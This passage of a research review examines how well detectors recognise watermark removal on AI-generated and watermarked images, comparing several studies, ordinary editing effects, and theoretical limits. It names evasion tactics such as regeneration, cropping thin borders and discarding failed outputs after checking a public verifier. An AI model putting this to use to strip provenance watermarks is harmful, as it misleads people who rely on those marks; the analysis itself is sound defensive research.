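Goonatilake and Ateniese measured watermark removal, picture quality and detection on different batches of pictures, with only 100 outputs per method for picture quality. To find out how often a single picture meets all three of their conditions for success, they ran five of the methods, all except Boundary Leakage, on watermarked pictures and examined 150 outputs from each. None of the pictures had been used to train the detectors or set their thresholds.

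One of the 750 outputs met all three conditions.

Multiplying the separate rates can understate or overstate success. Suppose a method removes the watermark from 10% of pictures, always preserves their quality, and escapes the detector 1% of the time. The product is 0.1%, but if every picture that escapes the detector has also lost its watermark, the true rate is 1%. Overstatement is more likely here, because the pictures a method changes least are probably both the hardest to detect and the most likely to keep their watermarks.

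Without testing the same pictures, one can only put limits on the joint rate. If a, b and c are the rates at which outputs meet the three conditions, the joint rate lies between

max(0, a + b + c − 2) and min(a, b, c).

The detectors' low miss rates explain much of the result. If a detector misses fewer than 1% of outputs, the joint rate must also be below 1%, however well the method removes watermarks and preserves quality. At miss rates between 0.05% and 0.91%, between zero and seven of 750 outputs would escape detection. One did, and it also met the other two conditions.

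This also means the result depends little on the LPIPS limit of 0.35. A looser limit could not have raised the count above one, because the other 749 outputs had failed the detector test, and a stricter limit could only have lowered it to zero. The limit would matter much more for a removal method that escaped detection by changing pictures heavily.

The test is less precise about individual methods. A method with no successes in 150 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 2%. The one successful output escaped only one detector. In a separate experiment, Goonatilake and Ateniese altered outputs until a fixed detector missed them, but a newly trained detector caught those same outputs.

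### Checking for shortcuts

A detector can score well for reasons unrelated to removal. UnMarker's output files, for example, averaged 485 kilobytes, compared with 366 for the clean pictures. A classifier using only file size reached an AUROC of 0.765 for UnMarker, but only 0.53 to 0.58 for the other methods.

Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore converted every picture to BMP, an uncompressed format in which pictures of the same dimensions have the same file size. The file-size classifier's score fell to 0.5, which is chance, while the real detectors' scores did not change. They also stripped the metadata and saved every picture again with identical settings, and the scores again stayed the same. They found no pattern in the metadata that distinguished the two classes.

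These controls rule out clues in the file around the picture, but they were unlikely to affect a detector that examines only pixels. Converting a picture to BMP leaves its pixels unchanged, so the detector should give the same score. Goonatilake and Ateniese acknowledge that the conversion cannot undo artifacts already in the pixels. If the clean photographs still carry faint traces of old JPEG compression and regeneration removes them, a detector could learn to flag pictures that lack those traces, and it would do equally well on BMP files. Applying JPEG compression to some pictures in both classes gives some of the removal outputs fresh JPEG traces, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

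They also checked that no recorded picture appeared in both the training and test sets. For NFPA, the records were not detailed enough to confirm that pictures derived from the same original were all in the same set. If some were split between the two, the detector's score could be too high. The same-image test does not have this problem, because its pictures came from a separately prepared set.

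A more serious risk for the five methods that use image generators is that a detector simply recognises generator processing. Goonatilake and Ateniese made control pictures for each family of methods by applying similar but lighter generative processing. These controls can show whether a detector flags every picture a generator has processed, but not how it would classify an innocent picture processed as heavily as a removal output. Goonatilake and Ateniese note that the controls also don't identify which stage of a removal method leaves the trace.

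UnMarker doesn't use a generator to rebuild the picture, so generator processing can't explain why its outputs are detectable. Its result is one of the most informative of the six for this reason and because its test set is large.

### What UnMarker changes

UnMarker alters a picture at both fine and coarse scales. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* explains that one part of the attack changes individual pixels to disturb fine detail. Another part uses filters to change groups of neighbouring pixels together, which affects the smoother structure where some watermarks are located.

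To measure the changes, Goonatilake and Ateniese subtracted each original picture from its UnMarker version. They then used a Fourier transform to separate the difference by spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine texture, and averaged its power over 5,000 pairs. For comparison, they did the same with differences between unrelated clean pictures from the same sources. The profile is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

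R(f) = log₁₀(P_change(f) / P_unrelated(f)).

An R of zero means UnMarker changed the picture at that frequency as much as replacing it with an unrelated picture would. An R of −1 means the change had a tenth as much power.

In the earlier version of the paper, UnMarker's profile started at about +0.6 for the broadest structures, crossed zero at structures about seven pixels wide, and fell to −0.25 for the finest detail. UnMarker was the only one of the six methods with a substantial positive region. The two regeneration methods had strongly negative values, down to about −4 for WatermarkAttacker at the coarsest scale.

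R measures the size of the change, not what the picture gained or lost. The current version therefore rules out the earlier version's interpretation of these figures as energy that the methods had added to the picture or suppressed in it. WatermarkAttacker's −4 means that the broad shading changed 10,000 times less, in power, than if someone had swapped in another picture, not that the method removed the shading. One would expect this from a method that preserves the composition.

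UnMarker's +0.6 seems too high. It would mean that UnMarker's changes to the broad shading had about four times the power of the changes from swapping in an unrelated picture, yet its outputs look much like the originals. The shape of the profile still fits an attack that works on coarse structure as well as fine detail.

The profile doesn't show that the detector relies on these frequencies. Testing that would require changing one range of frequencies at a time and seeing how the detector responds. The closest thing to this test was shrinking the pictures to half their width and height and enlarging them again, which destroys the finest detail. The detector's AUROC for UnMarker was still 0.986, so much of what it uses must be coarser detail.

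### Where detection weakens

Pictures on the internet have usually been compressed, often more than once. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested how JPEG compression affects UnMarker's trace, using an earlier detector than the one in their main results. They compressed clean and processed pictures in the same way.

| JPEG quality | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 0.1% false positives |
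|---|---|---|---|
| No added compression | 0.999 | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 90 | 0.997 | 96.6% | 91.9% |
| 85 | 0.994 | 93.3% | 27.8% |
| 75 | 0.977 | 74.5% | 28.2% |

When compression quality dropped from 90 to 85, the AUROC barely changed, but detection at the strict threshold fell from 92% to 28%. Compression had either raised a few clean pictures to very high scores or slightly lowered the scores of many processed pictures. The small rise at quality 75 is probably noise, since only about 15 clean pictures determine the threshold.

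Goonatilake and Ateniese measured detection rates separately for each level of compression. A platform that used one threshold for pictures compressed at many levels, often several times, would probably do worse.

Other edits affected the trace to very different degrees. In the earlier version of the paper, cropping, rotation, resizing and colour changes left detection of UnMarker close to 100% at a 0.1% false positive rate. Edge-preserving smoothing reduced it to about 15%, and another form of noise reduction to about 61%. Both remove fine texture, as JPEG compression does. Detection recovered considerably when the false positive rate was allowed to rise to 1%.

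UnMarker's detector did worst on images that were compressed, shrunk, compressed again and enlarged to their original size, to imitate what happens to a picture on social media. Its AUROC dropped to 0.766, about what file size alone had achieved on the original files. The detectors for the other five methods stayed at 0.995 or above, so this weakness is specific to UnMarker.

The study reports only AUROC for the social-media test, so those five scores don't show the detection rate at the strict threshold. In the JPEG results, an AUROC of 0.994 came with a detection rate of only 28% at that threshold. The five scores may also describe older detectors, because they are identical to those in the paper's earlier version even though the main results have changed.

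The drop to 0.766 does not prove that UnMarker's trace had disappeared, either. Each picture used to train the detector had undergone only one ordinary operation, so the training covered compression and resizing separately but not in this sequence. Training on pictures that have undergone the whole sequence might recover some of the loss. The detectors for disguised JPEGs improved greatly once researchers trained them on the right examples.

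The earlier version argued that an attacker who uses compression to hide the trace loses picture quality. At quality 75, the clean pictures had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.1 decibels, and more than 70% of their pixels had changed. But quality 75 is a common default in image software, and a forger may not need to compress anything on purpose. If a website compresses every upload, the forged picture looks no worse than the genuine ones next to it. A platform would do better to run the detector on each upload before compressing it, though this helps only if the picture has not already circulated elsewhere.

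### Knowing which method to look for

Goonatilake and Ateniese ran some of the methods on the full collection, which gave each of those detectors roughly 55,000 outputs to learn from. That makes the experiment a good test of whether a trace exists, but a platform that receives a picture without its history doesn't know which method to look for.

The platform could run all six detectors on every picture, but their false positives would add up. If each wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures and their errors are independent, about 5.9% of clean pictures would set off at least one. Goonatilake and Ateniese also trained a single detector on all six methods together. It caught 97.62% of outputs, so it missed a larger share than any of the separate detectors, but a platform would have only one set of false positives. It was still tested only on methods it had seen in training.

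Evennou and Kijak found lower detection rates using one detector for four removal methods and a much smaller collection of pictures. At a 1% false-positive rate, their detector caught 87–89% of the outputs of CtrlRegen, a close relative of CtrlRegen+, but at 0.1% it caught only 37–43%. Goonatilake and Ateniese's dedicated detector caught 99% of CtrlRegen+ outputs at 0.1%. The two studies also used different watermarks and applied the attack differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the dedicated detector alone.

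Yang and colleagues kept the separate detectors but trained each on only 100 processed pictures. Averaged over 23 kinds of processing, the detectors identified 83–88% of processed pictures at a 1% false positive rate. This is useful if a new removal tool appears and investigators can collect only a small sample of its outputs. Doubling the sample to 200 pictures improved detection by at most about four percentage points.

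Yang and colleagues suggest using such a detector when other evidence already points to a particular tool. For example, if investigators found removal software on a suspect's computer, they could train a detector on the software's outputs and run it on the disputed picture. A positive result would support the claim that the picture went through that software, but Yang and colleagues caution that it would not establish who owns the picture or what the person who processed it intended.

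## Detection of unfamiliar removal methods

Platforms will eventually receive pictures processed by removal methods that their detectors were not trained on. Goonatilake and Ateniese state that their results do not establish that a detector would recognise such a method.

One of the researchers' own experiments suggests that detectors may miss unfamiliar removal methods. They fitted a simple classifier to the internal features of the detector trained on all six methods, which had learned only to separate clean pictures from processed ones. The classifier identified which of seven groups a picture belonged to (clean, or the output of one of the six methods) with an average accuracy of 97.1%. Features from a general image-recognition network gave 60.0%, and guessing would give 14.3%. The detector therefore seems to have learned several signatures instead of one pattern common to all removal,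 although differences in subject matter between the groups may have helped the classifier. A new method could have a signature that no existing detector has learned.

### One detector for four methods

Evennou and Kijak built their detector for a defender who doesn't know which removal method the attacker used. They marked 5,000 photographs with two watermarks, TrustMark and the 256-bit VideoSeal, and ran four removal methods on the results. WMForger calculates small pixel changes. The other three use parts of image generators. SANA-VAE compresses the picture into a generator's internal description and rebuilds it, DiffPure adds noise and removes it with the FLUX.1 diffusion model, and CtrlRegen works much like CtrlRegen+.

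A single neural network learned to separate the outputs of all four methods from the original photographs and their watermarked copies. Evennou and Kijak set the thresholds on a separate batch of photographs. They counted a watermark as removed if more than one in a million unmarked pictures would match it equally well. The table gives their results in per cent.

| Method | Watermark | Bits still correct | Watermark removed | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 0.1% false positives |
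|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMForger | TrustMark | 50.3 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 81.5 |
| WMForger | VideoSeal | 50.0 | 100 | 99.8 | 80.1 |
| CtrlRegen | TrustMark | 50.3 | 97.8 | 88.8 | 42.7 |
| CtrlRegen | VideoSeal | 50.1 | 100 | 86.5 | 36.9 |
| SANA-VAE | TrustMark | 60.2 | 78.9 | 89.9 | 40.3 |
| SANA-VAE | VideoSeal | 50.0 | 100 | 86.5 | 34.2 |
| DiffPure | TrustMark | 50.4 | 98.1 | 67.5 | 25.3 |
| DiffPure | VideoSeal | 64.0 | 83.3 | 68.8 | 25.4 |

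Detection rates varied widely by removal method but little by watermark. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught nearly every WMForger output and about two-thirds of DiffPure's. At 0.1%, WMForger was the only method for which it caught more than half of the outputs.

In the abstract, Evennou and Kijak claim "state-of-the-art detection rates" at 0.1% false positives for every removal method tested, but this table shows that the detector missed three out of four DiffPure outputs at that setting. The claim is also easy to meet, because they note elsewhere in the paper that there was no earlier detector to compare theirs with.

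The detector still performed well when images were compressed, blurred or resized after the removal, with an AUROC above 0.988. Heavy added noise lowered the AUROC to 0.813 but visibly damaged the images. Lighter noise lowered it only to 0.980. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so these scores are a poor guide to performance at the 0.1% setting.

### Leaving one method out of the training

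All four methods in that table were in the training data. To simulate a new method, Evennou and Kijak retrained the detector four times, leaving out a different method each time and testing the detector on that method.

| Method left out | AUROC on the other three | AUROC on the method left out |
|---|---|---|
| WMForger | 0.9970 | 0.9876 |
| CtrlRegen | 0.9974 | 0.9845 |
| SANA-VAE | 0.9974 | 0.8682 |
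| DiffPure | 0.9998 | 0.7670 |
| Average | 0.998 | 0.902 |

The two columns cover different methods, so part of each gap could arise because the missing method is harder to detect even when the detector has trained on it. The other rows help to check this for DiffPure. When CtrlRegen was left out of training, the detector's AUROC was 0.9974 on the other three methods, which included DiffPure. If the test had equal numbers of outputs from each method, that figure is the average of three separate AUROCs. None of them can exceed 1, so DiffPure's must have been at least 0.992. It fell to 0.767 when DiffPure was left out of training, and most of that drop must come from unfamiliarity.

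Evennou and Kijak also report that the detector flagged 13.3% of DiffPure's outputs and 36.5% of SANA-VAE's when it had not trained on them, but they don't state the false-positive rate for those figures.

Training on a similar method apparently didn't help much. CtrlRegen and DiffPure both use diffusion models, yet a detector trained on CtrlRegen did worst on DiffPure. It did best on WMForger, which works quite differently from the other three methods. The amount of visible change is a better guide, since the detector's scores on unseen methods rose with it. WMForger's outputs differed most from the originals, with an average LPIPS of about 0.22, followed by CtrlRegen at 0.12, SANA-VAE at 0.09 and DiffPure at 0.07. However, four methods are too few to establish a rule.

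### Whether effective removal gives itself away

Evennou and Kijak find these results reassuring. They argue that methods that successfully remove watermarks tend to distort the picture more, so the detector works best on the attacks that matter most. Later in the paper, they make the stronger claim that effective removal requires visible degradation.

WMForger fits the argument that more thorough removal leaves more detectable traces, since it removed nearly every watermark, changed the pictures most and was the easiest to detect. DiffPure fits it only in the tests with VideoSeal, where it left 17% of the watermarks readable. Against TrustMark, DiffPure removed 98.1% of the watermarks, the highest rate of the four methods, yet it changed the pictures least and was detected least often.

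Many of DiffPure's outputs must have both lost the watermark and escaped the detector. At 1% false positives, the detector missed 32.5% of DiffPure's TrustMark outputs, and only 1.9% of the outputs still had a readable watermark. If both rates describe the same pictures, at least 30.6% lost the watermark and escaped the detector. At 0.1% false positives, the figure is at least 72.8%. Even for VideoSeal, the same calculation gives at least 14.5% and 57.9%. This detector had been trained on DiffPure, so one that had never seen it would probably do worse.

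Most of these outputs would also pass a test of image quality, since DiffPure's average LPIPS is far below Goonatilake and Ateniese's limit of 0.35. In their study, one output in 750 met all three of their conditions, while the share here is probably close to a third. Their detectors were specialized and trained on much more data, which may explain much of the difference, but a platform facing an unknown method would not have a detector specialized for it.

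Evennou and Kijak add that DiffPure takes a lot of computation and doesn't guarantee removal, which should deter an attacker who faces serious consequences if caught. This is reasonable for attackers who can't check their results, but someone who can submit pictures to a public verifier can discard the failures and release only the pictures that pass.

### Learning a new method from a few examples

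A defender who obtains a new removal tool, or some of its outputs, can train a detector for it. Yang and colleagues did this with their system, RemTraceNet, for each of 23 kinds of processing: twelve ordinary signal or geometric operations, five neural compression models, one conventional denoiser and five specialised attacks. Three of the attacks regenerate the picture with a diffusion model, and the other two are WMForger and NFPA. They labelled a picture as processed if the operation had been run on it, whether or not the watermark survived. Their figures therefore measure how well a detector recognises a known operation, and over half of these operations also have innocent uses.

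For every processed picture, the training data included a clean picture and a watermarked one that nobody had attacked, so "one hundred examples" means 100 pictures of each kind, or 300 in all. When software added the watermark to a finished picture, all three came from the same photograph. When the watermark was built in during generation, the clean and watermarked pictures shared a text prompt but could look quite different.

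### Four kinds of evidence

RemTraceNet looks for four kinds of evidence because different operations disturb different properties of a picture.

The network analyses the picture's fine noise and how that noise varies from place to place. Filters isolate the noise by cancelling the smooth parts of the picture and leaving the small differences between neighbouring pixels, much as in the detectors that Li and colleagues borrowed from research on hidden messages. To measure how the noise varies, the network divides the picture into regions 32 pixels wide and compares each with its neighbours, which can reveal patches that don't match their surroundings.

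For the third, the network uses a Fourier transform of the whole picture to measure how much of it is broad shading and how much is fine texture. It adds a wavelet transform that separates horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The fourth comes from the 8 × 8 blocks used in JPEG compression. The network builds histograms of the DCT coefficients, like those used in Stamm's day to detect earlier compression, and repeats this with the grid shifted by four pixels in each direction, as in the calibration test for disguised JPEGs.

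The final score gives equal weight to the whole picture and the most suspicious-looking quarter of its regions, so a strong local trace is less likely to be lost in an average.

Yang and colleagues tested how much each part of the detector contributes, using eight of the 23 operations. A version that used only the overall noise measurements had a detection rate 19 to 20 percentage points lower. Removing only the frequency evidence lowered the rate by one to three points, and removing only the JPEG-block evidence lowered it by two to four. The different kinds of evidence appear to overlap, since removing either of these lowered detection much less than relying on the noise measurements alone.

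### What 100 examples achieved

The main results are averages over all 23 operations and ten watermark configurations, at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. Five of the watermarks were in the training data and five were not.

| Picture width in pixels | Compared with | All watermarks | Watermarks in training | New watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Clean pictures | 87.35% | 91.28% | 83.43% |
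| 256 | Watermarked pictures | 88.17% | 92.03% | 84.31% |
| 512 | Clean pictures | 82.75% | 82.97% | 82.53% |
| 512 | Watermarked pictures | 82.88% | 85.62% | 80.13% |

The detectors distinguished processed pictures from clean ones about as well as from watermarked ones, so they can't have been relying on the presence of a watermark. They also detected 80–84% of processed pictures whose watermarks were absent from their training data. These results are good evidence against the suggestion in *Vanishing Watermarks* that recognising a processed picture requires knowledge of the watermark's pattern or its traces. A defender can apparently train a detector on one company's pictures and use it to recognise the same removal method on another's.

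Yang and colleagues ran a different test from Evennou and Kijak's. They changed the watermark and kept the removal method the same, so their results give no direct evidence about unseen removal methods.

Detectors trained on much smaller sets still worked to some extent. With ten examples, two for each training watermark, the four averages ranged from about 57% to 72%. The drop was largest for the wider pictures, which the detectors had never trained on.

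### Where the detectors were weakest

The worst results came from 512-pixel-wide pictures that a diffusion model had regenerated. The average AUROC was 0.98 for watermarks added to finished pictures. For watermarks built into the generator, it fell to 0.76 against clean pictures and 0.79 against watermarked ones.

Yang and colleagues don't attribute the drop to the type of watermark, because the two groups also differed in how the comparison pictures were matched. Detection may have been worse for the built-in watermarks because their clean comparison pictures were themselves AI-generated. The detector then had to distinguish pictures that had been through a diffusion model once from those that had been through one twice, which is probably harder than distinguishing regenerated pictures from photographs.

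If that is the reason, it limits Evennou and Kijak's results too. They tested removal only on photographs with added watermarks, but AI watermarks are mainly meant to identify generated pictures. They used untouched FLUX.1 pictures to measure false alarms, but did not test generated pictures whose watermarks had been removed.

In a single training run, averaged over both picture sizes and both comparisons, RemTraceNet detected 78% of NFPA outputs, 83% of diffusion regenerations and 89% of WMForger outputs. Its average was 83% for the five specialised attacks and 86% for all 23 operations, so including the ordinary operations does not greatly inflate the overall figure. Detection rates also varied among the ordinary operations, averaging 83% for the twelve signal and geometric ones and 94% for neural compression.

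Yang and colleagues also retrained three networks designed to find hidden messages. RemTraceNet beat the best of them, SiaStegNet, by 11 to 16 percentage points overall, but SiaStegNet was better at recognising neural compression and conventional denoising. A defender who cares about only one removal tool might do better with a different detector.

### Thresholds based on 100 pictures

Each result in the study comes from comparing 100 processed pictures with 100 unprocessed ones, so a 1% false-positive rate allows one false alarm. Yang and colleagues use the same test pictures to choose the most favourable threshold within that limit.

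The threshold lies just above the second-highest score among the 100 unprocessed pictures, so its false alarm rate in the test is 1%. If new pictures come from the same source, on average about 2% of them (2/101) will score above that second-highest picture, which is about twice the test rate. For any one detector, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Averaging over 230 combinations of operation and watermark makes the overall detection rate steadier but doesn't correct this bias. The test also can't measure the detection rate at 0.1% false positives, which would require at least 1,000 unprocessed pictures for each combination, and preferably many more.

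### Asking a generator to rebuild the picture

A detector that didn't need examples of the removal method would avoid much of this difficulty. *MarkNull*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, includes such a detector alongside its attack. The detector runs a diffusion model backwards on a suspect picture to estimate the noise the model could have generated it from, as a Tree-Ring verifier does. It then runs the model forwards from that noise and measures the LPIPS difference between the suspect picture and the rebuilt one.

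If a picture the model generated has not been altered, the model should be able to rebuild it almost exactly. A removal method may have added small changes that the model would be unlikely to produce, and these tend to disappear when the model rebuilds the picture. A large difference between the picture and its rebuilt version therefore suggests tampering.

The study tested this on two versions of its own attack, a slow one that optimises each picture and a fast one that uses a trained network. In both cases, attacked pictures generally had larger differences than untouched ones. For SleeperMark, a watermark trained into an image generator, the detector caught more than 90% of attacked pictures at a false-positive rate the study describes as low. The scores for attacked and untouched pictures still overlapped, particularly for the fast version.

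The untouched pictures in the test all carried watermarks and came from image generators. The test did not include camera photographs, which a diffusion model may rebuild less faithfully than its own output. AEROBLADE, the 2024 study by Ricker and colleagues, uses this gap to recognise AI-generated pictures. An ordinary photograph could therefore differ enough from its rebuilt version to look like a tampered picture.

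Another weakness is the threshold, which *MarkNull* chooses to maximise the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Under this rule, catching 90% of attacked pictures with 5% false positives (a difference of 85 points) beats catching 80% with 0.1% (79.9 points). A platform that checks a million pictures a day would much prefer the second. Choosing the threshold this way also requires scores from attacked pictures, so the detector partly depends on examples of attacks.

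The attack is designed to keep its changes within the range of pictures that a generator would naturally produce, while the detector relies on changes outside that range, so the detector works to the extent that the attack fails to stay within it. Nobody has reported testing the detector on other removal methods, so it is not known whether it can recognise unfamiliar ones.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

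The table shows that these studies differ in much more than their detection rates, so the rates alone don't establish that one detector is better than another.

| Study | Experience of the removal method | Unprocessed pictures | Threshold set on | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goonatilake and Ateniese, separate detectors | Thousands of outputs of one method | Photographs, art and generated pictures, some edited | Separate pictures | 99.1–99.9% |
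| Goonatilake and Ateniese, pooled detector | Thousands of outputs of six methods | The same | Separate pictures | 97.6% |
| Evennou and Kijak | Thousands of outputs of four methods | Photographs and watermarked copies | Separate photographs | 67.5–99.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 outputs of one operation | Photographs or generated pictures, with and without watermarks | The test pictures | 82.8–88.2% on average |
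| *MarkNull* | Used only to set the threshold | Generated pictures with watermarks | Scores of attacked and untouched pictures | Not reported |

Detection rates for the same removal method can differ widely between studies. For example, Evennou and Kijak detected 99.8% of WMForger's outputs, while RemTraceNet detected 89%. Goonatilake and Ateniese detected 99.6% of NFPA's outputs, while RemTraceNet detected 78%. The detectors with the higher rates had roughly 7,000 and 17,500 examples of the method, respectively, while RemTraceNet had 100. The watermarks, picture sources and thresholds also differed, so the gap doesn't show which detector has the better design.

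The percentages also measure different kinds of success. Goonatilake and Ateniese's detector scored high on WatermarkAttacker outputs that the verifier would have recognised anyway, while another detector can score lower on outputs that have actually lost their watermarks.

The detectors' results differ more at stricter settings. At a 0.1% false positive rate, Goonatilake and Ateniese's pooled detector caught 82.4% of outputs, while Evennou and Kijak's caught between 25% and 82%, depending on the method. A fair comparison would require running the detectors on the same pictures, with thresholds fixed in advance, and including at least one removal method that none of them was trained on.

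## Ordinary edits that look like removal

A removal detector can show what software did to a picture, but not why someone used the software. A person who asks an AI editor for a bluer sky can erase a watermark without knowing it was there, and the edited file may carry much the same traces as the output of a removal tool.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, distinguish benign, opportunistic and adversarial editing. A benign user wants a better picture and does not think about watermarks. An opportunistic user suspects that editing might weaken the watermark, and chooses a popular editor and a plausible instruction with that in mind. An adversarial user steers the generation process to defeat the verifier. The first two users can run the same software with the same instruction and get the same file, so no test of the picture could tell them apart. The paper's tables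 contain hypothetical figures, so they are not evidence of how often editing erases watermarks.

### How often AI editing erases a watermark

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, tested whether eleven existing watermarks and their own, VINE, survive editing. They ran each whole-picture editor on 1,000 watermarked photographs at five editing strengths, with instructions such as replacing an object or changing a colour. For local edits, they selected 10–60% of the picture. They also used a model to turn still pictures into videos and looked for the watermark in the frames.

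The table shows the percentage of watermarks the verifier still detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate. For comparison, the first column of figures covers regeneration, a deliberate removal method.

| Watermark | Regeneration | InstructPix2Pix, whole picture | MagicBrush, whole picture | UltraEdit, whole picture | UltraEdit, selected area | Turned into video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS | 99.5 | 83.5 | 88.5 | 7.5 | 99.6 | 13.6 |
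| StegaStamp | 91.1 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 51.2 | 98.8 | 30.9 |
| SepMark | 61.2 | 87.7 | 82.6 | 51.8 | 92.9 | 8.8 |
| TrustMark | 9.2 | 77.7 | 85.9 | 43.5 | 76.6 | 39.6 |
| VINE, more robust version | 99.7 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 36.3 |

A watermark that survives removal attempts won't necessarily survive editing. MBRS survived regeneration almost every time, but whole-picture edits with UltraEdit removed it from more than 90% of pictures. TrustMark showed the opposite pattern. Regeneration removed it from 91% of pictures, but edits with MagicBrush removed it from only 14%.

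The two UltraEdit columns show that a watermark's survival depends heavily on whether the user selects an area to edit. With a selection, the software leaves the rest of the picture alone, and StegaStamp survived 99% of the time. Without one, the same model erased it from about half the pictures. Lu and colleagues note that editors working from text alone often change the background too, whatever the user asked for. The new background can look like the old one but lack the watermark.

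The results show that ordinary editing can erase watermarks and that the rate varies widely. But these editors date from 2023 and 2024, and the test did not include SynthID, so the results don't give a rate for the products people use now.

### Why an edit resembles a removal

Lu and colleagues also tested how editing affects a hidden pattern. They added a ring to a photograph's frequency spectrum, ran an editor on the photograph with and without the ring, and compared the results. On average across 1,000 images, the editors mostly erased rings at middle and high frequencies, which correspond to finer detail, and left rings at low frequencies largely intact. Lu and colleagues suggest that image generators learn to get the overall content and layout right and smooth away fine patterns that don't matter for following the instruction.

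Regeneration removes watermarks in much the same way, by replacing fine detail with new detail from a generator. A detector trained on regenerated pictures could therefore mistake an edit for an attack. For example, one of the four removal methods in Evennou and Kijak's training data, SANA-VAE, only compresses a picture into a generator's internal description and decompresses it again. An editor built on the same generator would normally do that to every picture it handles. If the detector recognises this step, it could also flag pictures from people who only used the editor.

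Goonatilake and Ateniese's detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of their lightly processed control pictures, with the highest rate for NFPA. These rates give some idea of how often detectors mistake ordinary edits for watermark removal. But the controls for one method had only about 2% of their pixels repainted, and restyling a photograph can change far more.

Goonatilake and Ateniese also say that Evennou and Kijak found removal traces across image-editing pipelines as well as dedicated attacks. A detector that covers editing software could catch people who choose an editor because it may weaken the watermark, but it would also flag people who use the same software with no such aim.

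### Cropping a picture

Some watermarks fail after much simpler edits. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* tested VINE, which had survived AI editing better than its competitors, and found that its signal is concentrated near the edges of the picture. Cropping a strip a pixel or two wide from each side (0.7% of the picture) and enlarging the rest to the original size cut detection from 100% to 6.6%. Someone trimming a thin border from a screenshot could do the same by accident.

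In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in a watermark with a much stronger theoretical basis, which Gunn, Zhao and Song designed for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The watermark hides a secret string of bits, called a codeword, in the plus and minus signs of the numbers in the model's internal description of the picture. The verifier estimates those signs from the finished picture and checks whether they are close enough to a valid codeword.

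Francati and colleagues prove a limit on how much damage any scheme of this kind can tolerate. Suppose an attacker replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss. About half the bits will stay the same by chance, but the new string is random and unrelated to the codeword. A verifier that rarely raises false alarms has to reject such a string. Therefore no verifier, even one with the key and unlimited computing power, can be reliable against an attacker who can change slightly more than half the bits.

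The same reasoning works for codes with more than two symbols. With an alphabet of q symbols, replacing every symbol in a codeword at random changes about 1 − 1/q of them, and that is the limit. Francati and colleagues also construct simple codes that work right up to this limit. Changing as many bits as possible isn't the attacker's best strategy, because flipping every bit produces the exact complement of the codeword, which a two-sided test would detect.

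In their experiment, cropping and resizing flipped about half the signs, and the verifier's decoding algorithm consistently failed, though the picture still looked intact. Resizing recalculates every pixel, so it can disturb the hidden signs throughout the picture. An attacker could plan for this by having the model generate the picture with a spare border and then cropping the border away.

Some watermarks survive cropping. In Google's own tests, SynthID-O survived nearly all severe geometric changes. Where cropping does erase the watermark, a removal detector is little help, because people crop pictures all the time. Goonatilake and Ateniese point out that a detector might recognise that someone had cropped and resized a picture, but this wouldn't reveal why.

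Researchers have to decide in advance how a detector should treat ordinary edits. Goonatilake and Ateniese put cropped copies of untouched pictures in their clean class, which trains the detector not to flag cropping. The same training makes it likely to miss cropping done to remove a watermark. Yang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each operation but did not test whether any of them could distinguish malicious removal from harmless processing.

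### Whether a trace can show that there was a watermark

If nobody can feasibly detect a watermark without its key, a removal trace doesn't show that the picture was ever watermarked. Goonatilake and Ateniese's argument for this can be written as a short equation.

Let x be an unmarked picture from a generator, x_w a marked one from the same generator, K a removal method, and D any test that looks at a processed picture and guesses whether the original was marked. Running K first and D second gives a test for unprocessed pictures, T(x) = D(K(x)), so

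Pr[D(K(x_w)) = "marked"] − Pr[D(K(x)) = "marked"] = Pr[T(x_w) = "marked"] − Pr[T(x) = "marked"].

The right-hand side measures how well T separates marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key. The watermark's design guarantees that this separation is negligible, so the left-hand side must be negligible too. A removal detector that flags 99% of marked pictures put through K must therefore also flag about 99% of unmarked pictures put through K.

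The argument applies only if K works without the key, so it doesn't cover an attack such as Boundary Leakage, which exploits the verifier's decisions. It also covers only comparisons between marked and unmarked pictures from the same kind of source. If every marked picture came from a generator and every unmarked one from a camera, a test could separate them by recognising generated pictures. The investigator would then be relying on the picture's origin, and would still need to know that the generator watermarked everything it made.

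The verifier has the key, so the argument doesn't limit what it can find. A score just below the detection threshold could still be evidence that a watermark had been there.

### Watermarks that can be recognised without the key

The argument fails for many watermarks because someone without the key can still recognise them. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* trained a classifier to identify which of eight schemes had watermarked a single picture. Without any keys or access to the verifiers, the classifier was right 87.8–95.3% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right about one time in eight.

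The eight schemes include Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp, but not the one by Gunn, Zhao and Song. The argument covers only watermarks that are undetectable without the key, so none of this directly contradicts it. But the argument also can't rule out a test for earlier marking when the watermark was one of these eight.

The scheme by Gunn, Zhao and Song was designed to be undetectable, but its practical version falls short. Goonatilake and Ateniese cite recent cryptanalysis showing that someone without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked content in about 2²² (4.2 million) operations, a small amount of work for an ordinary laptop. The theoretical guarantee is that the computation needed for an attack grows rapidly as the designer increases the security settings. It doesn't ensure that the settings people can use in practice are high enough.

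This is of limited use to investigators, because both the classifier and the cryptanalysis look for a watermark that is still there, while an investigator with a removal trace has a picture whose watermark is gone. If the removal method has effectively replaced the hidden bits with random ones, the bits contain no information about whether there was a codeword, even if anyone could have detected the original watermark. Zhao and colleagues' theorem about regeneration gives a similar result when the method adds enough noise. A test for earlier marking would have to rely on whatever the removal method failed to erase.

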